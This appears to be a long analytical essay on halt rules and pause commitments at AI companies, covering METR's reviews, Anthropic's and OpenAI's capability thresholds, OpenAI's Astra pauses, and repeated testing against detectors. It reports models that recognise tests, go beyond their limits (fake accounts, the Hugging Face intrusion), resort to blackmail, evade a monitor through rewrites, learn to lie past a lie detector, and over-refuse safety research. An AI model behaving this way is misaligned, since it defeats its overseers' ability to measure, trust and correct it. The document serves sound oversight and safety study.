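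Overseers don't know how often a model recognises that it is being tested (t). They can estimate t by counting how often the model mentions being in a test, but a model may recognise a test without saying so. Any calculation that uses t is only as reliable as that estimate. A stricter pass mark doesn't help, because a model that recognises every trial would meet even the strictest one.

Better results on these evaluations can be hard to interpret. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive of the models they tested, and newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two disagree about whether the newer models did better because of better training or because they recognized the tests. Better training would mean the newer models are safer, but if they recognized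 the tests, their lower failure rate is no reason to relax any safeguard.

It can be dangerous for a model to mistake real use for a test, too. In the four incidents Anthropic found, its testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty configuration had connected it to the open internet. A model may do things in an exercise that it would avoid elsewhere, so test failures can also make misbehavior look more common than it would be in ordinary work.

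#### Making tests more like real use

One remedy is to build tests from real work. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method uses past conversations to predict how a new model will behave after release. AI Brief (2026) reports that the company analysed about 1.3 million conversations with identifying details removed, and that the method made models less likely to recognise a test. Its predictions of how often a behaviour would occur were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if it predicted a rate of 10 in 100,000, an error of that size would mean a real rate of about 7 or 15.

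That is accurate enough to set most pass marks. It is less useful for very rare harms, because even 1.3 million independent conversations without a failure would leave an upper bound on the failure rate of about 2.3 in a million. Past conversations also can't include the new tasks people will give a more capable model.

A period of restricted use, like the one OpenAI required for Astra, is another way to avoid the problem, because the work is real. If 100 employees each run ten sessions a day for ten working days, the company gets 10,000 sessions. If none has a serious failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 0.03%, assuming that the sessions are independent and the monitor notices every failure. But failures also do real harm, so the company has to limit the model's permissions during the trial. A model that behaves well with few permissions may behave differently once it has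 more.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low, up from very low in February, though it thought the evidence could still support the earlier rating. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

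They were much more critical of the evidence. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

These judgements are compatible. By Bayes' rule, a test that a model would probably pass whether it was aligned or not hardly changes the odds that it is aligned. Someone can therefore believe that the risk is low because of what the models can't do, while thinking that the alignment tests add little evidence. But that confidence lasts only while the models remain this limited. A more capable model could get the same scores on the alignment tests and be much more dangerous.

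METR had expressed similar doubts before. METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low, but thought that Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of misaligned reasoning that the tests wouldn't make obvious. When METR (2026) reviewed the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it again disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, partly because the model might have recognised the tests.

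"Low" is also too vague to settle whether Anthropic should have halted anything. If a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm, overseers should halt once the probability of danger reaches 0.1%, which many people would call low. A risk report would be easier to use as a halt rule if it gave a probability, even a rough one, and stated in advance what probability would be too high.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their October review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could check the reasoning but not most of the facts. Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any part of the review. It removed nothing, and its comments before publication led to small changes that did not alter the conclusions.

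On October 15, five days before the review appeared, Anthropic announced that six people from METR would get nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, along with company computers and workspace. Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to the Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. This access should make it harder for a company to leave out unfavourable evidence. Access alone can't fix a test that misses the problems it is meant to detect, although reviewers inside the company can ask for a better one.

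METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered the risks from automating AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

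## Company capability thresholds and promises to pause

METR's suspicion that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning threshold matters only if crossing it changes what the company does. Several AI companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or stop. Each threshold is a rule for halting a whole model. The company writes the rule before the model exists and must later apply it to itself, when stopping may be very expensive.

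### If-then commitments

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls these promises if-then commitments. The company promises to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if it needs more time to build them. By December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would write one.

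An if-then commitment requires a company to pause only if its model crosses a capability threshold before its safeguards are ready. A company that starts work on the safeguards early enough avoids the delay, so the commitment also gives companies a reason to start early.

Karnofsky proposes several criteria for choosing tripwires. The capability should pose a plausible threat and might emerge fairly soon. The safeguards against it should be hard to build, because companies can adopt easy ones right away. The possible damage should be very large, with a non-trivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. In principle, the safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, counting the benefits people lose through delay as a cost. For example, safeguards that cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe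 from 2% to 0.5% are worth up to $1.5 billion.

The damage estimate should allow for how people would react. A model that is very good at fraud might do less harm than first expected, because banks would improve their defences after the first incidents. People would have much less time to adapt to a pandemic.

Karnofsky's six candidate tripwires are the ability to

- guide a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon,
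- help a moderately resourced state build far more damaging weapons of this kind,
- make professional persuasion much cheaper for the same effect,
- greatly strengthen a moderately resourced state's hacking operations,
- greatly speed up the discovery or use of valuable new software flaws,
- automate or greatly speed up AI research.

In 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had crossed the company's version of the fifth, and Anthropic announced that it had met its own version of the sixth.

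To decide whether a model has crossed a tripwire, Karnofsky suggests designing a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could realistically run. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive, so companies would normally start with cheaper tests that any model capable of passing the limit eval could also pass. Failing one of these is good evidence that a model is below the tripwire, but passing proves little, so the company then has to run a harder test. If a model passes the limit eval, no practical test remains that could show it lacks the capability, and Karnofsky argues that the company should assume a strong possibility that the model has it.

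### The rule-out standard

Many models do too well on inexpensive tests to be cleared, but the tests don't prove them dangerous. Under a rule-in standard, a company treats such a model as below the threshold unless evidence shows otherwise, while under a rule-out standard, it treats the model as having crossed the threshold unless evidence shows that it hasn't.

If "shows" means 95% confidence, a rule-in standard requires added safeguards when the chance that the model has crossed the capability threshold exceeds 95%, and a rule-out standard requires them when it exceeds 5%. A cutoff based on how bad each kind of error is would be 5% if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm. It would be 95% if a false alarm were 19 times as bad as a miss, which is implausible for biological weapons.

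In October 2024, Anthropic moved from tests it had specified in advance towards a rule-out standard. From version 2.0 of its policy, it required a positive argument that a model was far enough from each threshold, because fixed tests might miss new risks or be stricter than the danger justified.

#### GPT-6 Astra's biology tests

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has two main levels for biology. A model is "High" if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without a person. To check for High capability, OpenAI gave Astra four tests of practical laboratory knowledge and set a score on each that would signal concern. On three tests, that score is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile gets. On the fourth,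 which covers tacit knowledge, it is what the experts' most common answers would score.

Astra refused some of the questions because OpenAI had trained it to avoid dangerous biology. OpenAI therefore reports each score twice, first with refusals counted as failures and then with refusals counted as successes. A third method leaves the refused questions out, and its results can be calculated from the other two:

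| Test | Mark | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 60% | 63.11% |
| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 43% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 86% | 90.00% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 57% | 63.46% |

The treatment of refusals changes only the result of the tacit-knowledge test, where the score is either 63.33% or 90% depending on how they are counted. The test has 60 questions, so these scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers. The difference of 16 consists of refusals and answers that Astra deliberately left incomplete.

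Counting every refusal as a correct answer probably overstates Astra's knowledge, since it would have got some of those questions wrong. But counting refusals as failures would be circular, because a model that refuses more would look less capable, and the company might then relax the safeguards that caused the refusals. Someone who found a jailbreak would also still get the knowledge those safeguards were blocking. Leaving the refusals out also puts Astra above the threshold, although this method could mislead if the refused questions were harder than the rest.

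Three of Astra's four scores were above their marks, and OpenAI gave it "precautionary" High treatment, while noting that laboratory studies with real people might eventually change this conclusion. OpenAI also thinks that two of the three tests may be saturated, meaning that they no longer distinguish between capable models. Suppose 95% of the models that could help a novice pass a test, but so do 90% of those that couldn't. A pass would then raise a 50% chance of danger only to 51%. Under a rule-out standard, a model in this position keeps its safeguards until someone builds a harder test. For Astra, a false alarm would mostly mean refusing questions needlessly.

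To avoid the problem of refusals, OpenAI also tested for Critical with a version of Astra that hadn't been trained to refuse. In four tests, the model had to predict the results of biological experiments, three of them unpublished. Astra fell short of the mark on every test. Its best result was 0.528 against a mark of 0.600 on one test, and 0.45 against 0.75 on another. OpenAI concluded that it didn't need to treat Astra as Critical.

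A low score can rule out a danger only if the test works. On an older test that OpenAI is retiring, the model had to pick out the working proteins in each group without being told how many there were. Some earlier versions of the model inferred that each group had only one, because a setting in the test environment had "single_true" in its name. Astra scored 0% on this test and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, but these scores are weak evidence of which model has more knowledge of biology. OpenAI set the new marks partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it expects to change them.

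### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

The best-known promise to pause appeared in the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels and matched them to levels of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) restated the promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptably low.

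Anthropic had already changed the details several times. In October 2024 it turned its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive independently into a "checkpoint", so that reaching it would lead to more tests instead of automatic safeguards. It also allowed six months instead of three between full rounds of testing, saying that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones. In May 2025, the month it first activated the safeguards for its third level of security, it stopped requiring that level to protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the threats didn't call for such protection, but the change shows that a company can loosen a halt rule without moving the threshold, by requiring weaker safeguards when it is reached.

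Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the promise to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic replaced it with

- a list of safeguards that it recommends for the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt alone,
- a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which the company grades itself on but doesn't treat as firm commitments,
- a risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

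One goal in the Roadmap was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic set this goal in February, with a deadline of January 2027, and met it in October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. A goal like this can improve safety, but missing it wouldn't halt a model.

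#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic said its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic had responded by adding safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but it persuaded few of them by saying only that it couldn't rule out a high risk.

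The second reason was that Anthropic could afford its third level of safeguards but thought the higher ones might be impossible for one company to achieve. A RAND report on protecting AI models from theft says that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is not currently possible. Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it said this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

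The company also argued that pausing while others continued could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Competitors' behaviour is a better reason for continuing when the danger is misuse than when it is misalignment, unless a pause would make the competitors speed up or become less careful. Suppose four companies have equally capable models and an attacker wants help with a weapon. If one company pauses, the attacker can use another's model, so the risk may hardly change. Now suppose each company's model has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe because it is misaligned. The total risk is 3.9% with all four models and 3.0% with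 three, so the company that pauses removes nearly a quarter of it.

#### Clauses about competitors

By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.4. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still contains promises to delay, but they depend on what other developers are doing. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, which are those that cross the threshold for automating AI research:

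| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches their overall level of safety |
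| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic makes no firm promise to pause when a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is the case it was worried about. It says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Even its firm promises require clear or strong evidence about competitors' models and safeguards, which Anthropic admits it will often lack. It is therefore free to proceed when it is uncertain about competitors, whereas a rule-out standard favours caution when a model's abilities are uncertain.

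Other companies have similar conditions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", such as being able to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. In the February 2025 version, the company described some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said it might not adopt them unless others did too. The September 2025 version requires a safety case, a detailed argument that the risk is manageable, before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

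#### Was the promise ever a tripwire?

Overseers set a tripwire in advance because they expect to have stronger reasons to continue once it is reached. A company's promise to pause at a capability threshold works the same way only if the company can't easily withdraw it as the threshold gets close. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

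Suppose a company's tests catch 90% of dangerous models, but there is only a 30% chance that it will keep its promise to pause when pausing is expensive. Its halt rule would then stop 27% of dangerous models. Improving the tests to catch 99% would raise that figure to about 30%, while making the company certain to keep its promise would raise it to 90%.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, before reaching the higher thresholds, and had always said the policy would evolve. A promise that a company can't keep offers little protection and may give outsiders false confidence. Critics reply that in 2023, when people were deciding whether to trust or join the company, Anthropic could have made the promise conditional on what its competitors did. The critics have the better argument about the word "tripwire", because a rule that a company can remove once it expects compliance to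 be burdensome is closer to a forecast of what the company will do. Such a rule may still be useful, as Anthropic's investment in stronger safeguards suggests, but overseers shouldn't count on it to stop a model.

#### Crossing the threshold for AI research

Anthropic had to apply the new policy in November 2026. The company considers the threshold for AI research met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if it sees or expects AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automation. If the effective resources behind a model normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the speed means two years' growth in one year, an 81-fold increase.

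Anthropic said in a stock-market filing on November 2 that it might "imminently" meet the threshold, and that it had failed to notice an earlier acceleration until afterwards, according to the news briefing *Anthropic* (Ghosts in the Machine, 2026). Eight days later, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models, according to the new filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). The day before the announcement, Anthropic had concluded, though with uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not itself met the threshold.

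Acting on a forecast makes sense for this threshold because measurement is slow. If the pace of progress doubles and a company needs six months to notice, its models will by then have advanced as much as they normally would in a year. The disadvantage is that forecasts give the company more room for judgement in both directions.

Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold brings stricter requirements for outside review and could bring the clauses about competitors into force, but it doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. On November 30, however, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company can therefore pause without a binding promise, but outsiders can't rely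 on a voluntary pause because the company can end it whenever it likes.

Many of them don't trust Anthropic to choose well. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that a statement about the company's risk-taking appeared the day before its November IPO and gathered more than 1,000 signatures, some from Nobel laureates. The IPO raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, so its investors now have a lot to lose from a false alarm.

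### OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI's framework also has a Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. Fortune reports that OpenAI had committed to pausing a model's development at this level until it had worked out further safeguards.

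The first pause came before any model reached that level. OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research clusters for work that could run code or reach the internet through tools after its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems during a hacking test. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. Its two-week training pause covered reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release.

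Meanwhile, new tests showed that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the incident, was much better at programming and hacking than earlier models. On the night of August 6, with its tests still incomplete, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI was in practice applying the rule-out standard, and its conclusion triggered the stricter security and monitoring rules for internal work with Astra.

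The pauses covered different kinds of work and lasted for different times:

| Work that OpenAI stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|
| Running advanced models in research clusters with code or internet tools | In stages, as OpenAI approved each piece of work |
| Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | After two weeks, on a smaller scale |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | August 28 |
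| Internal work with Astra that didn't meet the new security requirements | As each piece of work complied, with many still paused on August 18 |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 |

Work that met the new requirements continued during the pause, including some of Astra's training and testing. OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first, so the pause delayed that research less than other work. This is a sensible design for a halt rule, because stopping the research that would allow a restart prolongs the halt.

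On September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but it may have remembered some of them from training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test too, and used two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

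OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after this confirmation. The Critical level allowed release with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that it now had them. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for Sol. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also gave a limited set of organisations access first. Only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking abilities.

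### Was OpenAI right to stop before it was sure?

OpenAI restricted Astra on August 7 because of a suspicion that turned out to be correct. If the company had waited for confirmation, it would have run a model with Critical abilities under weaker security for another 25 days, only weeks after other agents had got out of a test. In that sense, the later evidence vindicated the rule-out standard.

But one correct alarm isn't enough to establish how often such alarms are right. If only one in five models that OpenAI "cannot rule out" as Critical proved to be Critical, the first would still have a 20% chance of being one of them. Confirming Astra's abilities also doesn't prove that it would have done harm without the pause. A decision to halt should also be judged by what the overseers knew at the time. If Astra had turned out to be only High, stopping on August 7 could still have been right.

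The main drawback was delay. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that Astra's release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks", partly because of the pause after Hugging Face and partly because of extra safety work. OpenAI said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delays to its research, but gave no figures. Customers had to wait for a better model, and people who defend computer systems had to wait longer for its most useful abilities.

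If, to use invented figures, the delay cost OpenAI and its customers $1 billion in total and the catastrophe they feared would have cost $100 billion, the pause had to lower the chance of that catastrophe by more than one percentage point to be worthwhile. That seems plausible for a model that could break into many well-protected systems and was in research clusters the company had just found to be insecure. If the delay cost $10 billion, the pause would have had to lower the chance by more than ten points, which is much harder to believe.

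The Hugging Face incident also showed that models below the threshold for a pause can cause real harm, since OpenAI had not rated any model as Critical when it happened. The company learned of the intrusion only a week later. Its later tests suggested that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. A lower capability threshold might have helped, but so would using those safeguards in its own tests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability, so there is little experience to compare it with.

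### Amodei's proposals for a slower pace

A company that pauses alone may lose customers to less careful competitors, so some company leaders have asked for rules that apply to all companies. Amodei proposed a three-step plan in September 2026. Companies would give independent evaluators nearly the same access that employees have, democratic governments and industry would jointly control the pace of AI development, and the United States would seek an AI safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

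Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) followed in November with principles for American legislation. They include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, and speed limits to keep AI from improving itself unchecked. The government could also block risky training. One speed limit would require a company that trains a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. RBC's *Глава Anthropic предложил меры по сдерживанию темпов развития ИИ* (2026), a Russian news report, also describes this wait.

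Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development in general, arguing that it is infeasible, that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, and that the benefits are too large to give up. A wait between generations is much milder. It would matter most if AI made development very fast, as the number of generations a company could build in a year shows:

| Time needed to build a generation | With no wait | With a 60-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
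|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 60 days | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| 10 days | 36.5 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

These figures assume that a company needs each model to build the next one and starts building it only after the wait ends. A 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, however fast development became. At the slower speed in the first row, the same wait would cut progress by a third.

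Unlike a capability threshold for a particular danger, a fixed wait doesn't require anyone to prove that a model is dangerous. This avoids the ambiguity that caused problems for Anthropic's policy, although regulators would still have to define a "much stronger" model. But a wait delays safe models as long as dangerous ones. It reduces the risk only if people use the time to find problems or improve safeguards, so it depends on the testing and outside evaluators that Amodei also proposes.

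#### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The objection is that large companies often welcome rules that hurt smaller competitors more than themselves. If audits and risk assessments cost $50 million a year, they add 0.1% to the costs of a company that spends $50 billion, but 10% to the costs of one that spends $500 million.

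This is a serious objection to auditing every developer, but lawmakers can answer it by exempting smaller ones. Anthropic's own policy recommends sparing them unnecessary burdens. The objection is weaker against the wait, which would mainly affect frontier companies and give others time to catch up. Amodei's interest in the rules is a reason to examine them carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong. Sacks's complaint also conflicts with Anthropic's stated reason for ending its promise to pause, because if companies can't stop alone and governments shouldn't make them stop together, no one is left to enforce a halt.

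### Weighing delay against risk in an economic model

Other critics stress the benefits people would lose if AI were delayed. The economist Charles Jones compares those benefits with the risk of extinction in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop for good, after which the risk disappears and consumption stays constant.

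Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly risk and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Another year of AI raises consumption by a share g, and its expected cost in lives is δv. Society should therefore continue while

g > δv, or v < g/δ.

With 10% growth and a 1% risk, g/δ is 10. Jones takes v to be about 6 today, so people should start using AI. As they become richer, v rises because life is more enjoyable and extra consumption adds less to it. They should stop when v reaches 10.

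How long society should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, v rises by 0.1 a year and society should use AI for 40 years. Consumption would then be 55 times higher, and the chance of extinction during that time would be 33%. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society shouldn't use AI at all under either assumption.

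Small changes in the inputs thus change the answer from 40 years to none, and nobody knows the yearly risk to within a factor of two. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lowers death rates, because going without AI would then mean more deaths too. The simplest model leaves out the main argument for a pause, that the risk would fall if developers had more time.

The same numbers can give a rough estimate of how much a pause must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. If AI would otherwise bring 10% growth, a year's pause leaves consumption about 10% lower in every later year. With v at 6, that loss is as bad as a 1.7% chance of extinction (10% divided by 6), so a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than about 1.7 percentage points. For a pause of 60 to 90 days, the required reduction is 0.3 to 0.4 points.

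Counting the lives lost to the delay raises these figures. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would halve that number, 30 million people, or 0.4% of the world's population, would die because of a year's delay, and the pause would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 2.1 percentage points instead of 1.7. This estimate includes only people alive today. As in Bostrom's calculation, counting future generations would justify a longer pause.

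By this calculation, someone who thinks advanced AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction should support one 90-day wait if the extra testing would remove about a twentieth of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at 0.1% should oppose it, because even removing the whole risk wouldn't justify the delay. Repeating the wait after every generation would cause the same delay each time, so each wait would have to reduce the risk by a similar amount to be worthwhile. The first few might do so easily if testing uncovered serious faults, but later testing might find little.

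## When a stopped design is revised and tested again

When a halt rule stops a design, developers usually revise and resubmit it until a version passes or they give up. A rule that is accurate on one submission can therefore fail over a series of them, because each resubmission gives a bad design another chance to pass.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose a test passes 10% of bad designs, and a developer submits ten versions of a design, all of them still bad. If the results are independent, the test stops all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes. Misses accumulate over repeated submissions in the same way that false alarms accumulate over many checks in a single run.

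The answer changes a great deal if the results are correlated:

| How the results are related | Chance that the first version passes | Chance that at least one of ten passes |
|---|---|---|
| The test gives every version the same result | 10% | 10% |
| 5% of bad designs have a fault the test can't detect, and versions of the rest pass 5.3% of the time | 10% | 45% |
| Independent | 10% | 65% |
| The chance of passing rises by 5 points after each failure | 10% | 98% |

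In the last row, developers learn from each failure what the test detects. Anthropic measured a similar effect in an April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. It took examples of reward hacking (getting a high score in training without properly doing the task) that its training monitor reliably caught, and asked the model to rewrite them to be harder to detect. After one rewrite, the monitor still scored every example high enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could rewrite each example up to 50 times and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% fell below that threshold.

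Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically hard, because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

#### Whether the version that passes is good

Some revisions will be good, so overseers also need to know the chance that the version that finally passes is one of them. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which each training method has a 10% chance of producing an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and start again with a new method, the model that eventually passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, however many they discarded.

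That result requires each method to have its own independent chance of working. A commenter on the post objected that alignment might be easy, so that many methods work, or hard, so that almost none do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that half of the methods work and an 80% chance that none do. The average is still 10%, but each failure is now evidence that the problem is hard:

| Attempt on which a model first passes | Chance that it is aligned |
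|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 6 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.6% |

Overseers who see only the final result would treat all five models alike. They need to know how many versions failed before it.

### Fixing the cause or quieting the alarm

When a model triggers an alarm, its developers can find and fix the cause, change the model until the alarm stops, or train the model against the alarm by penalising it whenever the alarm goes off.

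Anthropic's April report gives an example of fixing the cause. A model was refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. Staff traced this to an imbalance in its training data, which had taught it to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. They showed that these features caused the refusals, then corrected the imbalance without training the model on any AI safety requests. The fall in refusals was therefore good evidence that they had fixed the fault itself. But this approach takes time. Anthropic needed several months to develop its remedies for models that resorted to blackmail in tests, and it has left some other problems alone because it hasn't investigated their causes well enough.

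Making changes until the alarm stops is faster, but the alarm stops whether a change removes the fault or only hides it. Suppose developers have 20 possible changes, of which 2 would fix the fault, 6 would only hide it from the detector and 12 would do nothing. If they try them in random order until the alarm stops, there is a 75% chance that they have only hidden the fault.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Teaching Claude Why*. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of tests that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage or similar acts. Training it on about 10,000 examples of resisting very similar temptations reduced this to 15%. Examples with better ethical reasoning reduced it to 3%, and a larger set of them reduced it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Another dataset, one twenty-eighth the size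 of the largest, contained examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. A model trained on it did as well on the original tests as one trained on the largest dataset, and better on a broader assessment.

#### Training against the alarm

Training a model directly against an alarm makes it much more efficient at finding faults the alarm misses, because it learns from each undetected lie or shortcut how to produce another. In MacDermott's example, if the test is easy to evade, a model trained to pass it probably has only the original 10% chance of being aligned, not 50%. MacDermott illustrates the difference with someone who wants to give money to a French speaker. They will probably find one by asking strangers to translate a sentence, but if they first put up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, they will attract people who have looked up the translation.

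In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) trained a small language model using a lie detector to help score its answers. An undetected lie scored 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. When the detector caught 57% of lies, the trained model lied in 93% of its answers. With a detector that caught 95%, it lied in 8%.

At a detection rate of 57%, a model that lied at random would average only 0.29 points per lie (0.43 × 2 − 0.57), less than it would get for telling the truth. Lying scored higher than telling the truth because the model learned which lies the detector would miss. Many of its lies still looked more suspicious than honest answers, so a stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

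Training against a detector therefore doesn't always fail. The model also stayed more honest when the researchers penalised it more heavily for departing from an honest starting model, or used a training method that didn't let it experiment with its own answers. But they used one dataset and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and they don't know whether the results would hold for much larger models.

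### The bumpers proposal

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025) proposes a way to align early human-level AI systems through repeated revision and testing. The name refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The process is as follows:

1. Train a general model, then fine-tune it to be helpful, harmless and honest.
2. Audit it at several points with many methods, such as examining its internals and trying to provoke bad behaviour.
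3. If an audit finds a warning sign, look for the approximate cause.
4. Return to an earlier point in fine-tuning, change the training and try again.
5. Repeat until the warning signs stop, or change plans if the model keeps failing in the same way.
6. Release the model gradually, keep monitoring it, and go back to step 3 if new warning signs appear.

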